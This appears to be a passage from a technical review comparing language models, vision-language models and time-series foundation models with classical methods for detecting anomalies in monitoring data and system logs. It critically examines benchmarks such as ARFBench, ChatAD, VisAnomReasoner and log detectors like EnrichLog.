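The table includes macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. A model that always gives the same answer can have high accuracy if that answer is common, but its macro-F1 will be low.

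| Respondent | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 72.7% | 0.65 |
| Time-series researchers from outside the domain | 69.7% | 0.61 |
| Toto hybrid | 63.9% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, plots | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, plots | 61.3% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, plots | 58.1% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, text | 56.4% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, plots | 54.8% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, plots | 52.8% | 0.45 |
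| Qwen3 32B, text | 47.9% | 0.36 |
| Commonest answer to each type of question | 45.1% | 0.17 |
| Random choice | 24.5% | 0.23 |

The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 with plots extend about 3.5 points either way, so the difference between their scores means little. In April 2026, Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* listed the same models as the paper and nothing newer than GPT-5.4.

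Models did surprisingly badly at deciding whether a series contained any anomaly at all. GPT-5 was right 82.0% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have been right 84.7% of the time. GPT-5 had a higher macro-F1 than that baseline, 0.67 against 0.46, because it recognized some of the normal series. Its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it missed 11 of the 94 anomalous series and raised a false alarm on 9 of the 17 normal ones. Although 17 series are too few for a reliable false alarm rate, and these were difficult cases that engineers had thought worth posting during an incident, a monitor that flagged half of all normal graphs would be unusable.

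### Where plots help and where text does

GPT-5's advantage with plots varied greatly by type of question. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the commonest answer.

| Question | Plots | Text | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an anomaly? | 82.0% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Which metrics are anomalous? | 31.6% | 47.4% | 36.8% |
| When does it start? | 44.6% | 29.6% | 35.7% |
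| When does it end? | 68.8% | 38.7% | 34.4% |
| How large is it? | 65.8% | 51.4% | 17.1% |
| What type is it? | 59.6% | 50.0% | 32.7% |
| Are two anomalies correlated? | 63.5% | 56.9% | 42.9% |
| Which anomaly came first? | 61.3% | 59.0% | 48.5% |

Plots helped most with finding when an anomaly starts and ends. Part of that advantage probably arises because Xie and colleagues cut long series in the text prompts, and a model cannot find the end of an anomaly in readings that were left out.

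Text was better than plots for naming the anomalous metrics, as one would expect when plots are crowded and repeat colours, but the difference was only six of 38 questions. With plots, GPT-5 scored lower on these questions than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. An engineer who needs to know which of several servers has failed may therefore get a better answer from text, even though plots scored higher overall.

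Some errors came directly from how the plot looked. In one case, a line stayed at 1.0 but had several gaps where a system failure had interrupted the data. GPT-5 described the line as flat and missed the anomaly, which was the gaps. In another, GPT-4.1 found only noise in a crowded plot of disk activity, although one of the lines had begun to spike much more often.

Xie and colleagues sorted 50 errors from various models into three groups. They attributed 48% to misreading the data and 42% to ignoring some of the available information or lacking domain knowledge. The other 10% were failures to follow instructions. Reading the data more accurately would therefore still leave many of the errors in place. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read a pair of graphs correctly but reversed cause and effect, because it did not account for the system adding servers when a queue fills up.

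### What the captions contribute

A model might answer some questions from the caption alone. To measure this, Xie and colleagues removed either the plot or the caption.

| Input | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and caption | 62.7% | 47.2% |
| Plot only | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Caption only | 32.9% | 35.2% |

Without the plot, both models scored below the 45.1% that comes from always choosing the most common answer, so their overall scores do depend on the data. The exception is the question of whether there is an anomaly, which GPT-5 answered correctly 82.9% of the time without any data, slightly more often than with the plot. High accuracy on that question is therefore not evidence that a model can read the graph.

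Adding the caption raised GPT-5's score by six points but didn't change GPT-4o's. In principle a caption should help, because the same shape can mean different things. A small spike in unauthorized access attempts may be an attack, while a brief spike in response time may be harmless. GPT-5 seems to have been better than GPT-4o at using this information.

### Adding a model that reads the numbers

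Datadog responded to the limits of plots by also giving a model the raw series. Xie and colleagues joined Toto, the company's time-series foundation model, to Qwen3-VL 32B. Toto converts the readings for each metric into a representation. A small network combines that representation over time and converts it to a form the language model can use. Each metric then takes up the same amount of the prompt, however many readings it has. The language model receives these representations along with the plot and the caption.

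They trained the hybrid in three stages. After training on 12,000 synthetic questions, it scored close to zero because it usually reasoned without giving an answer. Training on 395 questions from real incidents raised its accuracy to 48.4%, still below the original Qwen3-VL's 52.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised the hybrid's accuracy to 63.9%.

The hybrid's accuracy is slightly higher than GPT-5's, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely and its macro-F1 is lower. The hybrid was also trained on real questions from Datadog incidents in the week after the period the benchmark covers, an advantage GPT-5 lacked. A fairer comparison is with a Qwen3-VL model that was trained on real questions from the same set but did not include Toto. That model reached 56.9%, so Toto seems to add about seven points, although the two models did not go through the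 same training stages. A version with Toto and a text-only language model reached 48.8%, so the plot was still useful.

The hybrid identified the anomalous metrics correctly 47.4% of the time, equal to GPT-5's score with text and well above its 31.6% with plots. But it found the start time in only 26.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the original Qwen3-VL. Combining each metric's representation over time may explain part of this gap by blurring the timing, but not all of it, because the text-only version combined its representations in the same way and scored 35.7%.

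### People and models

The human scores come from four Datadog researchers, two of them experts in monitoring software. They answered a random quarter of the benchmark, or 188 questions, whereas the model scores in the main table cover all 750. GPT-5 got 58 of those 188 wrong, an accuracy of 69.1%. That is less than four points below the two experts and almost the same as the other two researchers. Most of the ten-point gap in the main table therefore comes from the choice of questions. With only two people in each group, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

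GPT-5 and the experts often made different mistakes. Both experts were wrong on 23 questions, and GPT-5 answered 11 of these correctly. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. According to Xie and colleagues, the experts tended to misjudge exact times or misread the question, perhaps partly because the task was tedious. The models were more likely to lack domain knowledge or invent details. In one pair of graphs, the spikes occurred five days apart. One expert called them correlated, while GPT-5 correctly said they were not.

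Xie and colleagues report 87.2% accuracy for what they call a "model-expert oracle", which counts a question as correct if either the model or one expert got it right. This is an upper bound on the pair's accuracy, since achieving it would require a judge who always knows which of two conflicting answers to accept. Nobody has built such a judge, and one that good could answer many of the questions alone. If the pair settled disagreements by tossing a coin, their expected accuracy would be the average of their separate scores, or about 71%.

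Xie and colleagues call 87.2% a new "superhuman frontier", but two people would do just as well if a perfect judge chose between their answers. The two domain experts were both wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions, so they would score 87.8% under the same rule. The result shows that a second opinion could be valuable, but not that it has to come from a model. In practice, it is hard to decide which answer to trust when the two disagree.

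## Training models for the task

The language models in most of the tests so far were not trained to find anomalies. Developers have tried fine-tuning them on labelled anomalies with written reasoning, and some do the same for machine logs. Others leave the language model unchanged and give its internal representations to a classical detector. Still others replace it with a model pretrained on time series.

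### ChatAD: dialogues about short series

Fine-tuning on reasoning needs written examples, but public datasets usually mark anomalies without explaining them. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatAD*, had other language models write the explanations, using four roles:

1. A "consultant" (GPT-5) asks a question about a series, such as whether a dip is unusually deep.
2. A "client" (GPT-5.1) answers it.
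3. An "intern" (GPT-4o) reads the exchange and decides whether the series is normal or anomalous.
4. A "supervisor" compares this decision with the true label and keeps the exchange only if they match.

In one example, a storage system's activity drops to 7.0 in the thirteenth of 16 readings. The client correctly calculates a mean of 19.75 and a standard deviation of 4.92. It rates the drop as a strong outlier, but within the limit of three standard deviations. The program takes the verdict in the last turn, "anomalous", from the label. The model therefore learns from reasoning that leads to a verdict fixed in advance.

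This process produced 10,011 dialogues for about $2,000. Sun, Xu and colleagues added roughly 30,000 plain questions with labels and fine-tuned three models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training raises the probability of each token in the example answers.

A second stage uses a score S from 0 to 100 for each answer, half from a language model and half from people. The score sets a weight

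α = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(S − 60)))

and the training loss is α × L₁ + (1 − α) × L₂. L₁ falls as the answer becomes more probable, and L₂ falls as it becomes less probable. An answer that scores 80 has a weight of 0.88, so training mostly reinforces it, while one that scores 40 has a weight of 0.12. This stage was meant to improve other tasks, such as forecasting, and left detection accuracy unchanged.

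The table shows how well the models classified whole series as normal or anomalous before and after the first stage.

| Base model | Accuracy before | F1 before | Accuracy after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 0.52 | 92.2% | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 0.60 | 90.5% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 0.60 | 75.8% | 0.75 |

Judging from the published scores, about half of the test series are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every series would score about 0.67. All three models scored below that before training and above it afterwards. The best of three models that other researchers had fine-tuned for time-series questions scored 0.67. However, the study compares ChatAD only with nine language models, so it doesn't show whether ChatAD beats a moving average or an isolation forest. The series in the published examples have only 16 readings each, and a simple rule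 might work well on series that short.

Sun, Xu and colleagues also conclude that dialogue improves detection, since untrained Mistral's accuracy rose from 51.5% on single questions to 70.2% on multi-turn ones. However, the earlier turns probably contain strong hints, because the test dialogues come from the same process as the training dialogues, which kept an exchange only if it led GPT-4o to the correct label.

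### VisAnomReasoner: explanations of plots

VisAnomReasoner, the model introduced in *Tiny but Trusted*, reads plots and returns the start and end of each anomaly with an explanation. Its developers took 2,576 training series from four public collections. They gave four vision-language models each plot along with the true location of the anomaly, and asked for an explanation. They then kept the explanation with the highest reward:

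R = 0.3 × location + 0.3 × visual support + 0.1 × use of the axes + 0.3 × clarity

The location score measures overlap with the true anomaly, and a fifth model assigns the other three scores. Because the prompt included the true location, most of the useful selection probably comes from the fifth model's scores. The developers then fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce the chosen answers. They used the reward only to select training examples, not during fine-tuning.

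The next table gives results on 740 test series from the same four collections. A predicted interval counts as a hit if it overlaps any part of a true anomaly. VLM4TS uses an image model to propose anomalies and GPT-4o to check them.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisAnomReasoner 7B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| VisAnomReasoner 3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained on locations only | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
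| Isolation forest | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| VLM4TS | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sub-PCA | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Training mainly reduced false alarms, from 1,784 to 223 for the 7B model, while hits rose from 517 to 576. Including explanations in the training data seems to help, but most of the gain depended on choosing among several models' explanations. F1 was 0.62 after training on locations alone and 0.65 when all the explanations came from one model, Gemma 3.

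The scoring favoured models that read plots. Before comparing these models' predictions with the labels, the developers widened each predicted interval by 100 readings on each side, because exact positions are hard to read from an axis. They did not widen the classical detectors' predictions. Without the widening, only 56% of VisAnomReasoner's predictions overlap a true anomaly, which implies an F1 of about 0.58. Its lead over the isolation forest then shrinks from 0.26 to about 0.09. The model trained on locations alone would fall to about 0.31, well below the isolation forest.

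The classical detectors, by contrast, had to flag the top 5% of readings in every series. This threshold was reasonable for these data, in which 4.5% of readings are anomalous on average.

Every series in the main training and test sets contains an anomaly, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms on a healthy machine. In a further experiment, the developers added 413 normal series to the training data. The new model reported no anomalies in any of the 247 normal test series, and its F1 on the original test rose to 0.82. However, the normal series were synthetic, and real ones are likely to be harder.

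### How people rated the explanations

The developers also compared explanations from VisAnomReasoner and untrained Qwen2.5-VL. They chose 25 plots and took one explanation per plot from each model. Six volunteers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

| Criterion | Untrained model | VisAnomReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Claims are visible in the plot | 2.27 | 3.94 |
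| Type of anomaly is correct | 2.03 | 3.75 |
| Avoids unsupported claims | 1.91 | 3.84 |
| Justifies the decision | 1.75 | 3.85 |

Not every volunteer rated everything, but in 112 cases the same person rated both explanations of a plot. VisAnomReasoner's explanation had the higher average rating in 104 of these cases and the untrained model's in four. The other four were ties. The mean difference was 1.85 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.66 to 2.05.

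This is good evidence that training improved the explanations, though the 112 comparisons cover only 25 plots. The volunteers could also see the true anomaly and each model's predicted location on the plot. A model that predicted the wrong location would probably get low ratings however well it described the plot there, so the ratings partly measure detection. GPT-4o compared the same two models on all 740 test plots and chose VisAnomReasoner in 70% of cases, less often than the volunteers did.

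### Using a frozen model's features

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called features, which it updates at each layer. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) tested whether these features separate anomalies from normal data without fine-tuning.

They turned all the measurements from one moment into a single artificial token, rather than writing them as digits, by padding or interpolating the list until it was as long as the model's representation of a token. This avoids splitting numbers and keeps related measurements together. They passed windows of up to 128 such tokens through the model, reduced the resulting features to fewer dimensions, and fitted an isolation forest to them.

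The isolation assumption is that anomalies are few and lie far from normal data, so a few random cuts are enough to separate them. If h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate a window, its anomaly score is

s = 2^(−αh)

where α is a constant that depends on the depth of the trees. With α = 0.1, a window isolated after four cuts scores 0.76 and one that takes ten scores 0.50. The assumption can fail during a long fault, because many windows then look alike and form a cluster of their own. In SWaT, the water-treatment data, the average anomaly lasts long enough to fill about 15 windows of 128 readings.

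Hermary and colleagues used four multivariate datasets from servers, a pump and two water systems. They repeated the test with language models whose weights were random. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four datasets and, for the language models, over window sizes too.

| Method | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B features | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B features | 0.59 | 0.60 |
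| GPT-2 features | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3 features | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| MOMENT (small), reconstruction error | 0.46 | – |
| Chronos-2, forecasting error | 0.45 | – |

For comparison, Hermary and colleagues trained Anomaly Transformer on each dataset, and it averaged 0.73. The language-model features outperformed both an isolation forest applied to the raw readings and the two foundation models, although the researchers concede that the second comparison is not strictly fair because the isolation forest was fitted to all the test data. On the water-distribution data, the features of all four language models scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

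The results with random weights show that knowledge of language explains little of the performance. Transformers with random weights also beat simpler random networks, so the benefit seems to come from the architecture. A transformer combines each moment with earlier ones, which may make unusual sequences stand out even without training. Similarly, AnoLLM did almost as well on numerical tables when it started from random weights. Better ways of turning readings into tokens might still make pretraining useful, but this study doesn't show that they would.

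### Models pretrained on time series

Time-series foundation models avoid the mismatch between text and numbers. Most learn to forecast the next readings or to reconstruct hidden ones, and a detector uses their errors as anomaly scores. This works only if anomalies are harder to forecast or reconstruct than normal data.

Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested that assumption on five families: MOMENT, Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and TSPulse. They varied the size of the models and the length of the input. No family performed significantly differently from two rules that fit on one line of code. One rule scores each reading by the variance within a moving window. The other uses a squared difference, which for successive readings is

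sₜ = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)²

This is also the squared error of a forecast that repeats the last value, the method that beat Mistral and Chronos-2 on the wind turbine. Zhu and colleagues conclude that anomalies are not consistently harder for foundation models to forecast or reconstruct.

For example, suppose a lasting fault makes a pressure reading jump from 10 to 20, stay there for 500 readings and then return to 10. The squared difference between consecutive readings is 100 at the jump and at the return, but zero in between. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the same pattern in a foundation model. The model's error rose when the anomaly began and ended but fell almost to zero in between, because the model had adapted to the new behaviour. The resulting F1 was close to zero.

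Forecasting errors can even be smaller during anomalies than during normal operation. In tests by Hermary and colleagues, Chronos-2's errors had an AUROC of at most 0.28 on SWaT, meaning that a randomly chosen anomalous window had a smaller error than a randomly chosen normal one at least 72% of the time. Reversing the score would have worked much better on that dataset, but knowing to do so would have required labels.

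*Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem overgeneralization and finds that it often occurs in data dominated by slow variation. As a remedy, the paper adds a measure of the signal's complexity to the anomaly score.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, instead restrict what the foundation model can reproduce. They pass a few stretches of normal data through the model and find the main directions in which its features vary. A small added network then pulls the features of new data towards these normal patterns. This makes anomalies harder to reproduce, so the model's error on them grows. They report consistent improvements across several families of models.

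Others pretrain a model directly for detection. *Normality Constraint Learning* describes TimeRCD, introduced in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), as a model pretrained on synthetic anomalies to detect discrepancies with the surrounding data. Zhou and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to recognize artificial anomalies that differ from real ones.

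A detector also needs an alarm threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) compares new forecasting errors with past ones to produce a score that can be read as a false alarm rate. If the score is well calibrated, an operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal readings can set the threshold at 0.01. The method still misses anomalies that the model forecasts accurately.

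### A more favourable study

Park and Yoon (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *A Comparative Study of Adaptation Strategies for Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested Moirai, Chronos and Time-MoE on univariate series from TSB-AD, both as released and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning either updated every weight or trained small added components.

| Detector | VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| Time-MoE, all weights fine-tuned | 0.39 |
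| Moirai, best fine-tuning | 0.36 |
| SAND, a classical detector | 0.35 |
| Chronos, best fine-tuning | 0.34 |
| Sub-PCA | 0.33 |
| LSTM prediction error | 0.32 |
| Best foundation model without fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| Isolation forest | 0.23 |

Most of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues comes from the fine-tuning. Without it, none of the 12 foundation models beat SAND, Sub-PCA or the LSTM on VUS-PR, although five slightly beat all three on the area under the ordinary precision-recall curve. Park and Yoon conclude that foundation models consistently outperform traditional baselines even without task-specific training, but their tables do not support this.

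They also left out the one-line rules that Zhu and colleagues found so competitive, and they used TSB-AD's small tuning set for the final scores. They tried four learning rates and reported the one with the best average across all the datasets, which probably makes the fine-tuned scores too high. Moirai's advantage over SAND is less than 0.01 and could easily come from this choice.

Even so, the two studies are compatible. A general model can reproduce many kinds of pattern, including anomalous ones, and fine-tuning on the target data may restrict it to the patterns that are normal there. The gain for Time-MoE, from 0.32 to 0.39, is large enough to take seriously. But the main attraction of a foundation model is that it can be used on a new signal immediately, and fine-tuning gives that up.

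### Size and cost

Larger models have shown little advantage in these studies. In *On Cost-Effectiveness of Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Yassine, Cagliero and Vassio (2026) found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters matched some with more than 70 billion. Other results agree:

- Over five runs, VisAnomReasoner's average F1 was 0.75 with 3 billion parameters and 0.74 with 7 billion.
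- Features from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 beat those from the 7-billion version by 7 to 8 points of AUROC with the two better ways of making tokens.
- In Park and Yoon's test, a Chronos model with 9 million parameters had a VUS-PR of 0.32, while one with 710 million had 0.29.

These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, and they measure only detection. A larger model might still write better explanations or make better use of background information.

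A small model can still be slow if it writes out its reasoning. VisAnomReasoner takes 16.5 seconds per series on average, compared with 3.8 seconds for methods that prompt GPT-4o. However, those methods took up to 69.5 seconds in the worst case and could not process series longer than 14,000 readings. VisAnomReasoner's running time hardly depends on the length of the series because it reads a plot. Training ChatAD took 36 to 62 hours on A100 processors, depending on the base model.

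### Moving to new data

A trained detector is much more useful if it works on machines it has not seen. This is difficult because normal behaviour differs between machines. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes separating true anomalies from such differences as part of the main challenge.

ChatAD's gains did not carry over to a test set that Sun, Xu and colleagues built from a smart grid's electrical signals, with one normal class and 16 kinds of disturbance. All three ChatAD models had an F1 of 0.672, while Llama 3 scored 0.671 without any training for the task. Two other language models scored between these values. If 50.6% of the signals were anomalous, a detector that flagged everything would also score 0.672, so these models probably called nearly every signal anomalous. The second training stage raised the score only to 0.681.

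VisAnomReasoner did better on eight groups of series from TSB-AD that its developers had not listed among its training collections. The 7B version had an F1 of 0.63, up from 0.50 before training. Its average over five runs was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 3B version scored 0.50, the same as the untrained 7B model.

On the same test, isolation forest scored an F1 of 0.13 and Sub-PCA 0.12, both far below VisAnomReasoner. A poor alarm threshold may explain much of Sub-PCA's low score, since it had the best VUS-PR of all the univariate detectors on the full TSB-AD benchmark. If the detectors again had to flag 5% of readings, their precision on Yahoo's series could not exceed about 12%, because only 0.6% of those readings are anomalous.

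*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling Anomaly Detection?* compares two foundation models, Chronos-2 and Toto (the model inside Datadog's hybrid), with small neural networks. The two tasks were to detect unusual load on the drill's hook and unusual torque, which can be signs that the pipe is about to get stuck. Chronos-2 had the highest F1 on both tasks, but its lead was larger on one than on the other.

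## Anomalies in system logs

Logs should suit language models better than sensor readings do, because developers write log messages partly in words. Most software, including AI agents, keeps a log, and a large system can write millions of lines a day. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to logs. About two-thirds of that work is on anomaly detection or log parsing, which usually comes first.

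### From raw lines to templates

Suppose a storage server writes these four lines:

| Raw line | Log template |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 INFO disk-3: read of block 7741 completed in 12 ms | A: read of block X completed in X ms |
| 10:02:12 INFO disk-8: read of block 1190 completed in 10 ms | A |
| 10:02:14 INFO disk-3: read of block 7742 completed in 9400 ms | A |
| 10:02:15 WARN disk-3: retrying block 7743, attempt 1 | B: retrying block X, attempt X |

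A parser reduces each line to its log template, the fixed part of the message. Drain, a widely used parser, compares a new line with the templates it already has. If enough words match one of them, Drain assigns that template to the line. Otherwise it creates a new one. Parsers typically use only the message and drop the time, the severity level (INFO or WARN) and the name of the component.

A program then groups the lines. A session collects every line about one thing, such as a disk, so the session for disk-3 is A, A, B. A window takes a fixed number of successive lines, or all the lines from a fixed period. The detector classifies or scores each group. Large groups make alarms slow to check. *FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which engineers had to read about 300 lines for each false alarm, which took roughly 2.5 hours. Some detectors therefore judge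 every line separately.

Parsing can discard the evidence of an anomaly. The third line records a read that took 9.4 seconds instead of about 10 milliseconds, but its template is the same as that of a normal read. A language model that receives the raw line still has the number and the word "retrying", which suggests trouble even to a reader who has never seen that message, whereas "B" means nothing without past data.

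However, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) found in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* that parsing improved detection on some datasets and worsened it on others. They tested 672 combinations of dataset, simple detector and preprocessing. Their alternative to parsing also loses numbers. It replaces each one with 0 to keep the vocabulary small, so a message about 4 corrected memory errors looks the same as one about 4,000.

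### Detectors that use templates

The simplest detectors count the templates in each session. The session for disk-3 has two As and one B, so its counts are (2, 1). A classifier such as logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) learns from labelled sessions which counts are associated with faults. The counts don't record order, so the classifier can't distinguish A, A, B from B, A, A.

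DeepLog (2017) uses the order of log messages to detect anomalies. It trains an LSTM on normal sequences to predict the next log template, and raises an alarm if the actual template is not among the k most likely. Suppose that after two A templates in a row, the LSTM gives A a probability of 0.97 and B, the retry, a probability of 0.02. The retry then triggers an alarm with k = 1 but not with k = 2. DeepLog needs logs from normal operation but no labelled faults.

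LogBERT, from 2021, adapts BERT, a language model that uses the text on both sides of a word. It trains on normal log sequences with some templates hidden and learns to fill them in. It also learns to give normal sequences similar internal representations. It flags a sequence as anomalous if it often fails to predict the hidden templates.

These sequence models are most useful for contextual anomalies. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) found in tests that classical methods missed most of these anomalies, while DeepLog and another neural detector predicted them reliably.

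DeepLog and LogBERT treat log templates as arbitrary symbols. Later detectors use the wording of the messages. For example, NeuralLog passes raw messages through BERT, and LogLLM uses BERT to represent each message and Llama to classify the sequence. With larger models, developers can skip training and ask the model whether log lines are anomalous, with or without similar past lines in the prompt.

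### Prompted models against trained ones

*LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (Patel, April 2026) compared these approaches on four public datasets. The HDFS dataset comes from the Hadoop Distributed File System, which spreads files across many machines. The dataset has 575,061 sessions, of which 2.9% are anomalous. BGL, Thunderbird and Spirit come from supercomputers and have a label for every line.

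The table shows F1, the labels each method needs and the time per prediction. DeBERTa is a successor to BERT. The fuller prompt describes the system, gives timestamps and event frequencies, and lists warning words such as "error" and "fatal".

| Method | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit | Labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Training set | 12 ms |
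| Random forest on Drain templates | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Training set | 0.3 ms |
| GPT-4, fuller prompt, five-shot | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | A few | 890 ms |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | None | – |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 | None | 156 ms |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | None | – |

Fine-tuned DeBERTa did best on every dataset. GPT-4 needed both the fuller prompt and examples to match a random forest, and it was about 3,000 times slower. Judging all the HDFS sessions one at a time would take GPT-4 six days and cost about $4,800, compared with about three minutes for the random forest.

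The classical methods and the prompted models also made different mistakes. On HDFS, 45% of the classical methods' errors involved unusual sequences of ordinary events, and 32% involved templates absent from the training data. Prompted models handled the wording better but did poorly on unusual numbers, such as memory readings, where the right threshold depends on the system. The same weakness with numbers appears in time series.

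These scores warrant caution. For the supercomputer logs, Patel describes 20-line windows starting at every line. Spirit has 272 million lines, so running GPT-4 on every window would cost about $2.3 million. The GPT-4 scores must come from a sample, but Patel doesn't report its size, its share of anomalies, or how the data was split between training and test. Patel also reports that GPT-4 scored 0.89 on HDFS when given 1% of the labels as examples. That is lower than the 0.91 it reached with the fuller prompt and no examples, and 1% of the labels would be thousands of sessions, far more than a GPT-4 prompt could hold.

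The paper's introduction reports a gain of 8–12% from the fuller prompt, but its results show a gain of only about three points. Even that may come partly from the list of warning words, which a keyword search could use just as well.

### Fine-tuning, compression and noise

*Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, September 2026) found a much larger gap between prompting and training. The study trained on earlier logs and tested on later ones. The table gives F1 scores.

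| Method | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, fine-tuned | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.980 | 0.948 |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.526 | 0.609 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.449 | 0.598 |
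| Zero-shot prompt | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.576 |

The prompted model appears to be Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. Li, Wang and Lu also left out replies that contained no valid label, which probably raised the prompts' scores. They don't give the share of anomalies in the test sets. If it was half, every prompt's average score was below the 0.67 that always raising an alarm would get.

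Labelled data seems to matter more than changing the model's weights. Prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and trains only a few artificial tokens at the start of the input, yet it averaged 0.988. Model size mattered less than one might expect, since DeBERTa scored within 0.01 of models many times larger.

Storing Llama 2's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 barely changed its average F1, which went from 0.989 to 0.990. The study reports speed only on a relative scale, where 100 is the fastest method tested and 0 the slowest. Fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 90 at 16 bits and 96 at 8 bits.

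To test robustness, Li, Wang and Lu corrupted the logs' structure, their wording or the training labels in 5%, 15% or 25% of the data. Structural noise did the least harm. Fine-tuned Llama 2's F1 changed by only about 0.1% on average. The robustness score measures how little F1 changes, regardless of how high F1 is, so the step-by-step prompt got a perfect 100 with an F1 of 0.61.

### Too many alarms, and what past examples add

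Poor prompted detectors tend to raise too many false alarms. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, December 2025) tested five small open models on judging single log lines. Without further help, Llama 3.2 1B flagged nearly every line. Larger models were more selective but still raised far too many alarms. On BGL, Mistral 7B caught 99% of the anomalies, but three out of four of its alarms were false.

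Peng and colleagues then gave the models different kinds of background knowledge. Their own method, EnrichLog, starts from 20,000 labelled past log lines. A stronger model, usually GPT-5 mini, briefly explains why representative lines are normal or anomalous. For each new line, EnrichLog retrieves the most similar past lines and explanations and adds them to the prompt. LogPrompt instead adds 100 randomly chosen past lines, and RAGLog retrieves similar lines without explanations. The table shows F1 for Mistral 7B on 2,000 lines from each dataset, including Liberty, which comes from another supercomputer.

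| Input | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-alarm baseline | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| New line only | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Plus a summary of the documentation | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Plus 100 random past lines (LogPrompt) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Plus similar past lines (RAGLog) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Plus similar lines and explanations (EnrichLog) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

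Mistral improved greatly when given specific precedents but not when given general documentation. Llama 3.2 1B, however, got worse with EnrichLog on most datasets, perhaps because it could not handle the longer prompt. Another limitation is that the Thunderbird sample contains only 28 anomalies.

It is unclear how much the language model contributes to this success. The search alone might nearly solve the task, since a program could copy the label of the most similar past line. Peng and colleagues don't report testing this. They found that the choice of search model hardly mattered, and suggest that normal and anomalous lines are usually very different, in which case copying labels would work well.

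The strongest evidence that the model contributes something comes from lines with ambiguous templates. In BGL, some templates cover both normal and anomalous lines, so a detector that used only the template could not tell them apart. On 5,181 such lines, Mistral with EnrichLog scored 0.92, compared with 0.79 for RAGLog and 0.64 for the always-alarm baseline.

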